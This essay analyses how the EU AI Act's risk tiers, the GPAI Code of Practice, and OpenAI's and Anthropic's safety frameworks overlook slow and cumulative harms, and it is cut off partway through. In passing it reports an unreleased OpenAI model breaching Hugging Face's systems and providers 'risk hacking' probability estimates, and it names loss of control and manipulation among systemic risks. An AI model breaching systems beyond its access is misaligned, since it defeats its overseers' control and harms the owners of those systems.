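# Slow and cumulative harms that AI risk tiers overlook

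## What risk tiers sort, and what makes a harm slow

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems into risk tiers according to how dangerous they are, and each system's tier determines which duties apply to it. Software that ranks job applicants falls into a high tier with a long list of duties. A chatbot that drafts emails and answers questions for millions of people every day falls near the bottom, and the main duty of its provider (the party that develops a system and places it on the market) is to let people know that they are talking to a machine.

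This seems about right for any single use. When someone asks for a politer version of a letter, the worst likely outcome is a clumsy phrase or a wrong date, and a regulator could read ten thousand such exchanges without finding one that called for action. But the same person may come back every working day for ten years, and so may most people in the same profession. If relying on the tool gradually wears down a skill, or if a slight slant in its advice pushes millions of readers the same way, the damage will not be visible in any single exchange. The term "slow harm" covers damage that shows up long after the exposure that caused it, builds up from many small contributions, or does both.

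### Why regulators sort by risk

Regulators sort by risk mainly because they have too few people and too little time to treat everything alike. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) traces the approach's popularity to Britain in the 1990s, when policy makers were reacting to what they saw as a crisis of over-regulation. Ranking firms and activities by risk let them concentrate on the highest risks and leave lower-risk businesses mostly alone. Food safety agencies and financial supervisors also adopted the method.

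A regulator with a small staff sets priorities even if it doesn't acknowledge them. In *Risk-Based Regulatory Regimes*, an interview in The Regulatory Review, the legal scholar Julia Black recalls a legal services regulator that reviewed its own inspections and found that staff spent most of the summer visiting firms by the seaside. When a regulator ranks its priorities explicitly, outsiders can at least dispute its reasons.

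The EU also had a legal reason to use tiers. Its treaties require legislation to be proportionate, but the Act defines AI systems broadly enough to include spam filters and video games. Gasiola, in *Rebuilding the pyramid*, describes the tiers as a way to reconcile the two, since the Commission's impact assessment had argued that putting the same burdens on every system within the definition would be disproportionate. In the Act's preamble, the European Commission's *Recital 26* likewise says that rules should fit the "intensity and scope" of the risks, which leaves room for counting how many people a system reaches.

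The trouble with ranking risks is how to treat the low ones. Black says nobody would argue with targeting high risks, but it is hard to decide how much to spend on low ones, which "cumulatively could have a reasonably high impact over time". Black and Baldwin (2012) also point out in *When risk-based regulation aims low* that regulators tend to look first at high risks, while low-risk firms and activities make up most of what they oversee.

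Meat inspection, one of Fry's examples, shows that the method works well when a hazard can be detected at the time of inspection. Inspectors in the EU look for signs of bacteria such as *Salmonella* and examine any suspect animal or carcass further. The bacteria are already present that day, and people who eat the meat fall ill within days. If a chatbot erodes a skill over ten years, an inspector would find no comparable sign on the day of its release.

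### The AI Act's levels and dates

The Act bases its tiers on its definition of risk. Under Article 3(2), on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, risk combines how likely an "occurrence of harm" is with how severe the harm would be.

The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring. High-risk systems are legal but must meet the full set of safety requirements. They are high-risk either because they are part of a product such as a medical device or because their use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight sensitive areas and specific uses within them. Chatbots and generators of synthetic content require some disclosure to the public. All other systems count as minimal risk, a tier that according to the Commission includes the vast majority of AI systems.

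Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but the high-risk duties have not yet started. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Legal scholars disagree about whether chatbots have a risk tier of their own. The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* page shows a four-step pyramid with chatbots under "limited risk", and much of the legal literature follows it. Gasiola objects that the disclosure duties are not a tier, because they attach to any system that meets their conditions, including high-risk systems. On that reading, the letter-writing chatbot is a minimal-risk system with a disclosure duty. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, comes close to the same view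 on its *Risk levels* page, which lists customer service chatbots together with spam filters among uses without particular risks. The dispute changes little for slow harm, because under either reading the user learns that the other party is a machine, but nobody has to examine the effects of years of use.

### Latent harm, cumulative harm and mixtures

Asbestos is a standard example of latent harm, which appears only after a long delay, called latency, from the exposure that caused it. A shipyard worker who breathed in the fibres as a young man might feel well for thirty or forty years and then develop mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. A five-year study of new shipyard workers would have found almost no mesothelioma, but that would not have shown that asbestos was safe.

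Cumulative harm comes from many contributions, each too small to matter alone. A river can absorb the fertiliser that washes off one farm. But when two hundred farms and a few sewage works drain into the same river, the nutrients feed thick blooms of algae, and when the algae die, their decay uses up the oxygen that the fish need. An inspector who visited each farm in turn could truthfully pass them all. The harm need not take long to appear, since the fish can die in a single hot week once the total is high enough.

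Antibiotic resistance is both delayed and cumulative. One course of treatment kills the susceptible bacteria and leaves a few hardier ones behind, but it has almost no effect on the world's supply of working antibiotics. Decades of prescriptions can make the drug fail. A patient for whom it fails may never have taken it before, so surveying a product's users will miss people it harms.

A widely used AI system could in principle do harm in any of these ways. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) uses social media as its example of accumulation, since a single post may affect a user's mental health only slightly, but the effects of many posts add up. As with the river, harm could also come from many sources at once. A dozen writing tools, each from a different provider, could each contribute a little to the same change in how people write or think,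 and no provider would see the total.

Rare, sudden harm is a separate problem from slow harm. If an AI component in a power grid fails and blacks out a city, everyone notices at once, and investigators can work back to the cause. It is hard to estimate the probability of such events beforehand, especially if they have never occurred, as in Gasiola and colleagues' example of someone using AI to create a bioweapon. The contributions to slow harm happen all the time, but it is hard to notice that they add up to anything.

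Heavy use can make acute harm look cumulative. Suppose that one conversation in ten million leads to a serious injury and that a chatbot handles twenty million conversations a day. It will then contribute to about two serious injuries a day. A test that looked only at single conversations would miss this total, but the harm isn't cumulative in the sense above, because each injury matters by itself and can be counted. Regulatory Frontlines' *Risk governance and risk based regulation* (2019), a blog post for regulators, cautions against sorting frequent small risks once and for all. Some risks grow when nobody attends to them, because people take them more often or manage them less well.

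### Baseline and background rate

To recognise slow harm, an investigator needs a baseline, which is a measurement of conditions before a system came into use. For the river, this might be a fish count from before the farms expanded, and for the writing tool, essays that students wrote unaided the year before their school adopted it. Nobody can collect a baseline later. Once nearly everyone uses a tool, it is also hard to find comparable people who don't.

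The background rate is how often a harm occurs without the suspected product. Asbestos shows how much this rate affects how easily a harm is detected. Mesothelioma is so rare among people not exposed to asbestos that a handful of cases in one shipyard stood out. Asbestos also causes lung cancer, but those cases were far harder to pick out because smoking had already made the disease common.

Many of the harms that people worry about with chatbots, such as loneliness, poor concentration or weak writing, resemble lung cancer more than mesothelioma because they are already common. If 100 in every 1,000 people would develop a condition anyway and a product adds one more case, the total rises to 101. No doctor or teacher will notice that increase from their own experience, but across ten million users it comes to 10,000 more people.

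### One test, one system, before release

The Act's definition of risk does not by itself exclude slow harm. Much depends on which "occurrence" the probability refers to. In Gasiola and colleagues' comparison, the probability that a given interaction causes harm is nearly always low, but the probability that some interaction causes harm during the year is much higher, because it accumulates across users and over time. The definition allows either reading, and the Commission has not prescribed a method for calculating risk that would settle the choice.

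How the Act combines probability with severity also matters. Gasiola and colleagues argue that it screens for severity first, since Annex III lists only uses with grave potential effects, and considers probability afterwards, mostly as a reason to let a system out of the high tier. They defend this order as a way to keep rare but grave violations of rights from disappearing in an average. The order works poorly for cumulative harm, because each contribution is mild and is screened out before anyone asks how often it happens. A common small harm would at least be counted under expected risk, which multiplies the probability of each possible harm by its severity and adds up the results.

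The European Parliament once proposed wording that came closer. Its negotiating text, reproduced by the legislation tracker Digital Policy Alert, defined "significant risk" partly by the "duration of its effects" and by whether it could affect many people or a particular group. The final Article 3 does not define the phrase, although it still appears in the rules for classifying systems. Article 3 does mention reach when it defines systemic risk, but that term applies to the most capable general-purpose AI models, which have separate rules.

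Delay also makes a harm's probability hard to estimate. Gasiola and colleagues contrast two ways of treating an event that is missing from the data. A frequentist, who reads probabilities off observed frequencies, may put its probability at zero. A Bayesian starts from a prior estimate, which keeps the probability above zero even before the first case. Gasiola and colleagues warn that providers could deliberately adopt the frequentist reading and collect little data, because no observations would then mean no risk. They call such manoeuvres "risk hacking". With latent harm, even a provider that honestly records everything it can in the year before launch will find zero cases of something that takes ten years to appear.

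There is still a reasonable argument for leaving the bottom tier alone. Gasiola and colleagues describe the minimal-risk level as a decision to accept some risk because the burden of regulating it would outweigh the benefit. That decision is hard to fault for a spam filter, but for a chatbot that millions of people use daily, it depends on estimating the effects that are hardest to predict.

A wrong estimate is also hard to correct. Providers of high-risk systems must run post-market monitoring, collecting evidence about a system's performance and harms after release. Providers of minimal-risk systems have no such duty, so the monitoring that might reveal a slow harm covers only systems already classed as high-risk. Gasiola finds no procedure in the Act for moving a minimal-risk system to a higher tier if it poses significant risks in practice but matches none of the listed criteria, and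 calls this a significant loophole. The Commission can add new uses to Annex III, but it must first assess the risk, and the evidence for a slow harm may not exist yet.

Drug regulators, environmental agencies and software engineers were dealing with delayed and accumulating damage long before AI law existed. For AI, the question is whether a tier test applied once, to one system, before release can detect slow harm, and what can compensate when it can't.

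## Sorting an AI system into a tier under the EU AI Act

To find its system's tier, a provider checks the bans in Article 5, then the two routes into the high-risk tier in Article 6, then an exemption that removes some systems from that tier, and finally the disclosure duties in Article 50. Time and scale matter for some of the bans, but after that they hardly matter until a system is already in the high-risk tier.

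### Banned practices

Two of the Act's bans apply only if a system causes "significant harm" or is reasonably likely to cause it. Article 5(1)(a) covers systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that distort behaviour by exploiting someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

Small harms can add up to a significant one. Recital 29 in the Act's preamble, in explaining the ban on exploiting vulnerable people, includes "harms that may be accumulated over time". Suppose a shopping assistant persuades confused elderly customers to spend five euros a week on things they don't need. No single purchase does significant harm, but after four years each customer has lost about a thousand euros, and the provider could not defend the system by arguing that each purchase was small.

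It is less clear whether small harms to different people also add up. Article 5(1)(a) mentions significant harm to a "group of persons". Article 5(1)(b) mentions only individuals, although the recital also refers to groups. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the bans contain no specific method for calculating risk, as Gasiola and colleagues point out. A provider that accepts that harm can accumulate must still decide how many months and which users to include in the total.

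These bans will miss most slow harm simply because they apply only when a system distorts behaviour. A chatbot can weaken a user's skills by being useful, without manipulating the user.

The European Union added two more bans in its 2026 Omnibus, on AI that produces intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and on AI that produces child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026. A provider can break them without intending that use if the system's design makes such output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken reasonable safety measures. Those measures must also correct observed or reported misuse. Lawmakers can therefore hold providers responsible for uses they did not intend, though in these cases the harm is visible in a single image.

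### Intended purpose

The provider's intentions matter much more for the high-risk tier. Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as described in the instructions, advertising, sales material and technical documentation. Misuse falls outside the intended purpose by definition, even when the provider can foresee it.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, is the main guide to how regulators will apply the term "high-risk". The guidelines were due by 2 February, and the Commission has no formal timetable for adopting them, according to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*. The Commission's help desk for the Act, on its page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (European Commission), still describes them as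 a draft awaiting formal adoption. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Under the draft, a provider must assess a system's intended purpose before putting it on the market, so the system can be high-risk before anyone has used it. This makes sense for exam-grading software, whose purpose is plain from the start, but it means the provider classifies the system without any data on its effects. The definition of intended purpose also doesn't refer to how many people will use the system or for how long, so a homework helper for one school has the same intended purpose as one for every school in Europe.

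If a provider presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently rule out high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as intended. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. This rule could bring some widely used chatbots into the high-risk tier, but only because they could, for example, screen job applicants. The provider could take its chatbot out of the tier by clearly excluding such uses, however many people kept using it for everything else.

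### AI in regulated products

Article 6(1) covers AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices and toys. It applies only if the AI system is such a product or a "safety component" of one, and the product needs a conformity assessment by an independent body before sale.

A component can qualify as a safety component because its job is to prevent danger or because its failure would cause danger. Cuatrecasas' *Draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives examples from the Commission's draft. Lane assistance qualifies because its failure could cause a collision, and software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently qualifies because a fault could produce carbon monoxide.

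The Omnibus narrowed the term two months after the draft came out because the European Union was concerned that the old definition would cover too many systems. A component now has a "safety function" only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. Components that serve solely for convenience, user assistance, automation, efficiency or quality control, with no bearing on safety, don't qualify. A product also no longer counts if it needs an independent assessment only for an unrelated reason, such as its use of the radio spectrum. The Omnibus also moved machinery out of the Act's direct duties, and the Commission must write matching requirements into the separate law on machines by August 2028.

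Despite this narrowing, a component still qualifies under the new Article 6(1b) if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety, so the gas appliance software would probably remain high-risk. But slow harm often involves no failure. A talking toy may work exactly as designed and still, over several years, take the place of a child's friends. Its speech software is not a safety component if it has no safety function and couldn't hurt anyone by breaking down.

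### Annex III and the way out

The other route, Article 6(2), covers systems whose intended purpose matches a use listed in Annex III, in areas such as education, employment and access to essential services. The European Commission describes this list as exhaustive. Only the Commission can change it, through a delegated act, which amends details of a law.

The Commission's draft considers the combined effects of several AI systems in one situation. If a provider splits a recruitment tool into modules that each perform a harmless task but together shape the decision about an applicant, the provider must treat them as a single system. The same applies to AI agents that work together. But this rule covers only the combined influence on one person's case, not the influence of one system on a million cases or of a dozen competing systems on the same population.

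Article 6(3) then lets a provider take an Annex III system out of the high-risk tier if the system is meant to do one of these things:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for;
- improve the result of completed human work, such as polishing the language of a manager's finished promotion report;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a finished human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
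- prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing files or finding the relevant legal provisions.

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things like people's health, reliability or performance at work. Predicting how people will behave is profiling, though sorting them by age may not be.

Article 6(3) refers to systems that pose no "significant risk of harm", but the European Commission's draft provides for no separate assessment of that risk. The draft treats the article's four conditions as exhaustive. *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), from the legal blog Data Protection Report, also stresses that providers should read the conditions narrowly.

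This reading has mixed results for slow harm. A provider can't leave the high-risk tier by pointing to a clean record, which matters because a system with long-delayed effects will have a clean record for years. But a system that meets a condition leaves the tier however large its total effect might be. The Commission's example of a program that polishes promotion reports assumes that the program doesn't change the ratings and that managers check the result. If the program slightly toned down the praise in reports about women, a manager checking one report might see only an ordinary edit. Across thousands of companies, such edits could affect who gets promoted.

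The provider decides whether the exemption applies, writes down its reasons, and registers the system in an EU database. Market surveillance authorities can overrule this assessment and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. The Omnibus kept the registration duty but removed two required items from the entry: a short summary of the grounds for the exemption and a list of the EU countries where the system is available. The European Union presents this as a way to cut costs without weakening protection. Authorities can still request the written assessment, but the list of countries was the only item in the entry that gave outsiders any idea of how widely an exempted system had spread.

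### Disclosure duties and the remainder

Article 50 applies alongside the tiers. Providers must tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must mark synthetic text, sound and images so that software can detect them. Deployers, the parties that use a system under their own authority, must disclose deepfakes and tell people when they use emotion recognition on them. The European Union gave providers of generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output.

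The rule that AI-generated content must be marked is partly a response to cumulative harm. According to Recital 133, generated content affects trust in information in general and creates new risks of manipulation "at scale". One unlabelled picture does little damage to that trust, but many together can do more, so it makes sense to mark every picture. The duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine does much less about harm from long use, because someone who has talked to a chatbot every evening for three years already knows it is a machine.

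Everything else falls into the minimal-risk tier, where the Act encourages voluntary codes of conduct. Article 4 still requires providers and deployers of any AI system, including those in this tier, to support their staff's understanding of AI, though since the Omnibus they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The duty does not extend to the general public.

### Which event has the probability?

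The Act's definition of risk does not specify which event its probability refers to. Gasiola and colleagues illustrate the problem with a forecast of a "40 percent chance of rain." This might mean that it rains at some point on 40 percent of such days, or that it will rain for about 40 percent of today, in which case it will almost certainly rain before evening.

The same ambiguity arises with AI. Suppose that one interaction in a million causes harm, that the system has 10 million users, and that each user has one interaction a day. The expected number of harms in a year is then

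10,000,000 × 365 × 1/1,000,000 = 3,650.

For one user, the probability of at least one harm during the year is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^365 ≈ 0.000365, or about 0.04%.

If the harms occur independently of each other, the same system gives these answers:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| A given interaction causes harm | 0.0001% |
| A given user suffers harm during the year | about 0.04% |
| At least one user suffers harm on a given day | more than 99.99% |
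| At least one user suffers harm during the year | practically 100% |

A provider could truthfully call harm "extremely unlikely" based on the first row, and a regulator could truthfully call it certain based on the last. The individual's figure matters to someone deciding whether to use the system, while the total of 3,650 matters to a health service that has to treat the injured. A rule about a product's effect on the public should at least account for the total.

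Even the total across 3.65 billion interactions would miss harm that is cumulative in the strict sense, where the damage comes from the whole series, as when years of relying on a tool erode a skill. The probability that any one interaction causes such harm is arguably zero, so the total would also be zero. An assessment would have to estimate the probability of an event like "this user has lost the skill after five years", and nobody can do that by sampling conversations.

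### Severity first, and risk hacking

The definition is equally vague about how to combine probability with severity. Expected risk is Σ P(E) × s(E), where P(E) is the probability of an event and s(E) is its severity. Gasiola and colleagues instead read the Act as taking a "severity-first" approach. As an invented example, suppose we score severity from 0 to 100 and set the threshold at 50. System A does harm of severity 80 to one user in 100,000, which gives an expected risk of 0.0008 per user. System B does harm of severity 2 to one user in ten, which gives 0.2. System B has 250 times the expected risk, but a severity-first test would exclude it before considering probability and examine only System A further.

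The evidence for this reading is good. The Act restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places because of its effect on people's rights, regardless of how likely any particular injury is. A regulator could catch System B without giving up the protection against System A by using both tests and examining any system that fails either one.

Gasiola and colleagues also think that fundamental rights law calls for a balancing test. It would compare a system's expected risk with the benefits of its purpose, and the reduction in risk from regulation with the costs of regulation. Under such a test, the case for regulating a mildly harmful system would get stronger as it spreads, because ten times as many users means roughly ten times as much harm to prevent, while many compliance costs, such as writing documentation, rise much more slowly. But the EU's lawmakers did most of the balancing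 in advance, for whole categories of systems.

All this leaves room for risk hacking. If the provider in the example above tests 100,000 conversations before release, and the true rate is one harm per million, there is about a 90% chance that it will see none. It could then report a probability of zero. A more cautious analyst with the same data would use the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, about 3 in 100,000, and would warn of up to 109,500 harms a year. Gasiola and colleagues recommend asking for estimates under several interpretations, to show how much the result depends on the one chosen.

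If the Commission's draft stands, providers would have little scope to manipulate the Article 6(3) exemption through probability estimates, because it wouldn't require them to make any. Their leeway would instead be in how they describe the system's purpose and tasks. Probability estimates would still matter for the two bans that depend on significant harm and for the risk management required of providers of high-risk systems.

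### Three systems, step by step

#### A companion chatbot

The provider of an app that acts as a friend, and that people use every evening, begins with Article 5. The app is illegal if it manipulates people into staying or exploits the age of its teenage users, and significant harm is reasonably likely. Recital 29 supports counting harm that builds up over months. If the app does not manipulate or exploit people in these ways, the provider next checks whether it is a regulated product. It is not, unless the provider puts it into a toy or sells it as a medical device.

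The closest match in Annex III is emotion recognition, which involves biometric data, meaning data about the body or about physical behaviour such as gait or voice. The European Commission gives the example that analysing typed text to determine an article's tone doesn't count. On that reasoning, an app that infers sadness from a user's typed messages falls outside the category. If the provider adds a voice mode and the app infers sadness from the sound of the user's voice, it probably becomes high-risk. Yet the slow harm that people worry about, the user's dependence on the app, could be the same in both versions.

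The text-only app therefore ends up as a minimal-risk system with a disclosure duty.

#### A coding assistant

A tool that writes and corrects computer code falls well outside the Act's bans and is not normally a safety component of a regulated product. Annex III includes safety components in critical infrastructure such as the electricity supply, but a general programming aid is not intended as one. A tool limited to writing and correcting code is therefore minimal-risk, with at most some duties under Article 50. If the provider advertised it as a way to monitor and rank programmers, however, it would fall under Annex III's employment heading, and the profiling exception would probably block any exemption.

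The classification would stay the same if most programmers in Europe used the assistant and the code they produced became gradually harder to maintain. The Act may also miss dangerous results further along, for example when the code ends up in the control software of a waterworks. If that software is not itself an AI system, the Act doesn't apply to it, even if an AI system wrote all of it.

#### A tool that summarises benefit files

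A benefits office uses a tool that summarizes each claimant's medical reports on one page, and a case handler then grants or refuses the claim. The tool falls under Annex III, which covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits. The provider therefore turns to Article 6(3), which exempts some Annex III systems from the high-risk tier.

The European Commission discusses a nearly identical tool and exempts it as performing a narrow procedural and preparatory task, because it only summarises and the handler must review the relevant information in the reports. Small differences in function change the result. A chatbot that tells the handler a claimant's age is exempt, but one that answers legal questions about the claimant's case is high-risk. A system that flags possible fraud is also high-risk, even though a person investigates every flag.

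The exemption for summaries is hard to reconcile with the rest of the draft. Elsewhere the Commission does not treat a task as narrow and procedural if the system labels material as more or less useful, and a system does much the same when it leaves material out of a summary. In the Commission's main example of a preparatory task, the system qualifies because it supplies general legal references and doesn't analyse the case at hand, but a summary of someone's medical reports is entirely about that case.

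Much also depends on the handler's review. Suppose the office handles 200,000 files a year and the summary omits a decisive symptom in one file in a hundred. Handlers who read the reports will catch most of the 2,000 omissions. But if they gradually come to trust the summaries and skim the reports, claimants will lose money they are entitled to, and each refusal will look like an ordinary decision. The provider assessed the tool before it was on the market, when no handler had had time to get into the habit of skimming.

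If an authority later rejected the exemption, whether the high-risk duties applied would depend on when the tool came onto the market. Under the European Union's revised rules, high-risk systems that came onto the market before those duties start are covered only after a significant change in their design. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, but a private company's system has no such deadline. It could grow from ten thousand users to ten million without becoming subject to the duties, as long as its design did not change significantly.

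### Where the Act does count time and scale

The Act does take some account of time and scale. Article 27 requires public bodies and some private deployers of high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use, stating how long and how often they intend to use the system and which groups it is likely to affect. Article 15 deals with feedback loops, in which a system that keeps learning takes in its own biased outputs as new data, so that a small bias can grow. Both provisions cover information that would help in judging slow harm, but they apply only to systems already classified as high-risk.

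The European Union's Omnibus added Article 4a, which extends the power to process sensitive personal data to providers of AI systems outside the high-risk tier. It allows but does not require them to use such data, under strict safeguards, to look for bias, especially where outputs feed into later inputs.

Size does bring duties for very large online platforms and search engines. The Digital Services Act, a separate EU law on online services, requires them to assess every year the systemic risks they create, including serious effects on people's mental well-being. If an AI system is part of such a service, or is itself one, the European Union makes that assessment the starting point for examining the system. It also cites the "reach" of these services among its reasons for giving the Commission power to enforce the AI Act against them. A companion chatbot large enough to qualify would face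 some of the scrutiny that the tiers fail to provide, but a dozen smaller chatbots with the same total number of users would not.

Reach also counts under Article 7, as it does in the rules for general-purpose models. When the Commission considers adding a use to Annex III, which it must review every year, one factor is the extent of the system's use.

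## Checking whether other tier schemes count time and scale

Outside its risk tiers, the EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, the large models that companies build into chatbots, coding tools and many other products. A companion chatbot classed as minimal-risk may run on a model whose developer must consider what the model could do to public health or to society as a whole, so these rules might cover a slow harm that the tiers miss. That depends on whether the rules count harm that arrives late and add up harm across uses. The same questions apply to AI companies' own safety frameworks and to the EU's law on online platforms.

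### Systemic risk in the AI Act

Providers of models with "systemic risk" have the heaviest duties in this part of the Act. They must assess and reduce that risk, test their models by attacking them, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

Article 3(65) sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either through the models' reach or through "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on areas such as health, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale "across the value chain", meaning through the products other companies build on the model.

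Much of this definition suits slow harm better than the tiers do. It mentions reach, and people can foresee a harm that will take ten years to appear. An effect on society as a whole also need not be visible in any one person's case.

The obstacle is the requirement that the risk be specific to the most advanced models. Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, warn that it may exclude large-scale discrimination and hallucinations (false statements that models present as fact), because less advanced systems cause these problems too. Machine-learning systems have been making biased decisions since the 2010s. The same reasoning would exclude most of the slow harms that people fear from chatbots. For example, a student can stop learning to write by having an older chatbot write their essays. Read literally, the definition could even stop covering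 a model as it ages, because its capabilities fall behind the most advanced ones while its number of users may still be growing.

In practice, the Act sorts models mostly by computing power. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. That number is fixed when training ends and doesn't measure use. If one model took 5 × 10^24 operations to train and has 50 million daily users, while another took 2 × 10^25 and serves 5,000 researchers, the presumption covers only the researchers' model. Hacker and colleagues point out that the threshold can also miss smaller systems that critical infrastructure depends on.

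The European Commission can make up for this by designating a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act lists seven factors for it to consider, including how many businesses and end users the model reaches. But the Commission has to act first, and it looks at one model at a time.

Looking at one model at a time is an odd way to treat systemic risk, given that the idea comes from finance. There, as Hacker and colleagues recount, the term describes losses that spread from one institution to another until the whole system is in trouble. They distinguish the failure of one widely used model from failures in which several models go wrong in the same way. If six companies' chatbots all gave slightly over-optimistic pension advice, millions of people might save too little.

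### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which experts drew up and published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that follows the Code is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act the Code covers.

The Code names four systemic risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. Providers must also compile a wider list of risks that their own models might pose. An appendix lists six features that contribute to making a risk systemic. The risk may grow with a model's capabilities, grow with the model's reach, develop quickly, have compounding effects, be hard to reverse, or have an asymmetric impact.

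Speed counts in favour of treating a risk as systemic, though a slow harm can still qualify. Reach and difficulty of reversal can support treating a slow harm as systemic. For example, a skill that a whole profession has lost would be hard to restore because nobody would be left to teach it. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, lists "compounding or cascading" as a feature, which suggests one harm setting off others, although "compounding" alone could mean small harms adding up.

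The Code also requires, as an essential characteristic, that a risk be specific to the most advanced models. According to Hacker and colleagues, the drafters disagreed about whether to concentrate on extreme dangers or give equal weight to harms that already affect many people. Large American providers and people worried about existential risk both wanted the emphasis on extreme dangers, and the resulting compromise favors their position. Hacker and colleagues accept one argument for the compromise, that the Act's own definition leaves the drafters little discretion.

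They expect the Commission to begin with the named risks and leave discrimination mostly to the rules for high-risk systems. This is reasonable for a biased hiring tool, since Annex III covers hiring. But the high-risk rules mostly don't cover the effects of years of homework help or companionship, because most of the systems involved are minimal-risk.

### OpenAI's framework

The leading AI companies use their own tier schemes to decide what safeguards a model needs before release or during development. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It tracks a capability only if the resulting risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable".

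A harm meets the last criterion if people feel it immediately or if it becomes inevitable because no feasible measure would remedy it. A slow harm such as asbestos exposure could pass, because nobody can remove the fibres from a worker's lungs, even though the disease is decades away. A harm that builds up gradually but is still reversible would fail, however large.

Cumulative harms could meet OpenAI's size requirement. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and it doesn't require the harm to happen in one event. If reliance on AI lowered the output of 100 million workers by $2,000 each, the loss would be $200 billion.

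OpenAI's measurability criterion is harder to meet. It requires a test of the model's capabilities that closely tracks the potential harm. Testing a model can show whether it gives useful instructions for growing a pathogen, but not how well its users will write in five years. The "net new" criterion excludes outcomes that people could already bring about with the tools of 2021. That would rule out much loneliness and distraction, although OpenAI leaves room for harm on a scale that was previously impossible.

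OpenAI says it sets the bar high so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their magnitude, while its other safety work deals with lesser harms. In 2025 it removed persuasion from the framework, saying that persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". Instead, it bans using its products for political campaigning, investigates influence operations and studies how its models affect emotional well-being. Fortune (2025) reported that the 2025 changes split safety experts. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the framework applies only to specific, named dangers that meet every criterion.

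A good argument for concentrating on sudden harm is that a company can't respond to a catastrophe that is over in a day, so it has to prepare beforehand, whereas a harm that takes ten years leaves time to notice and change course. But that time is only useful if someone is measuring against a baseline. Otherwise, a company could go all ten years without learning that anything had changed.

OpenAI is now revising the framework. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, attributes the revision to signs that its coming model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and to an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes that incident as a breach of Hugging Face's systems by an unreleased OpenAI model. The announced changes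 concern monitoring, security and alignment (making models behave as intended), not the criterion on sudden or irremediable harm. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI was still applying the framework and linked to its 2025 update.

### A single incident

OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, is meant to meet legal requirements, including the EU Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. It works alongside the Preparedness Framework and covers the same four risks as the Code. It defines systemic risk to include the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, "arising from a single incident".

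These figures come from the California law, which defines catastrophic risk in the same terms. They are far lower than those in the Preparedness Framework, but the single-incident requirement excludes almost all cumulative harm. If a chatbot contributed to 60 deaths in 60 separate conversations over a year, the total would exceed the figure for deaths, but no single incident would come near it. A delayed harm could still count if it followed from one event, such as the release of a carcinogen.

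OpenAI still calls its approach to harmful manipulation "exploratory", and thinks monitoring after release may work better against this risk than testing models beforehand. This also holds for slow harm, since laboratory tests can't reproduce years of use. But OpenAI has in mind influence operations and election interference, and an investigator looking for coordinated propaganda has no reason to examine a lonely user who talks to a chatbot for four hours a day.

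### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, a term Anthropic uses for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December. Anthropic says it keeps the policy narrow to focus on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and it deals with other concerns through its usage rules and research on societal impacts.

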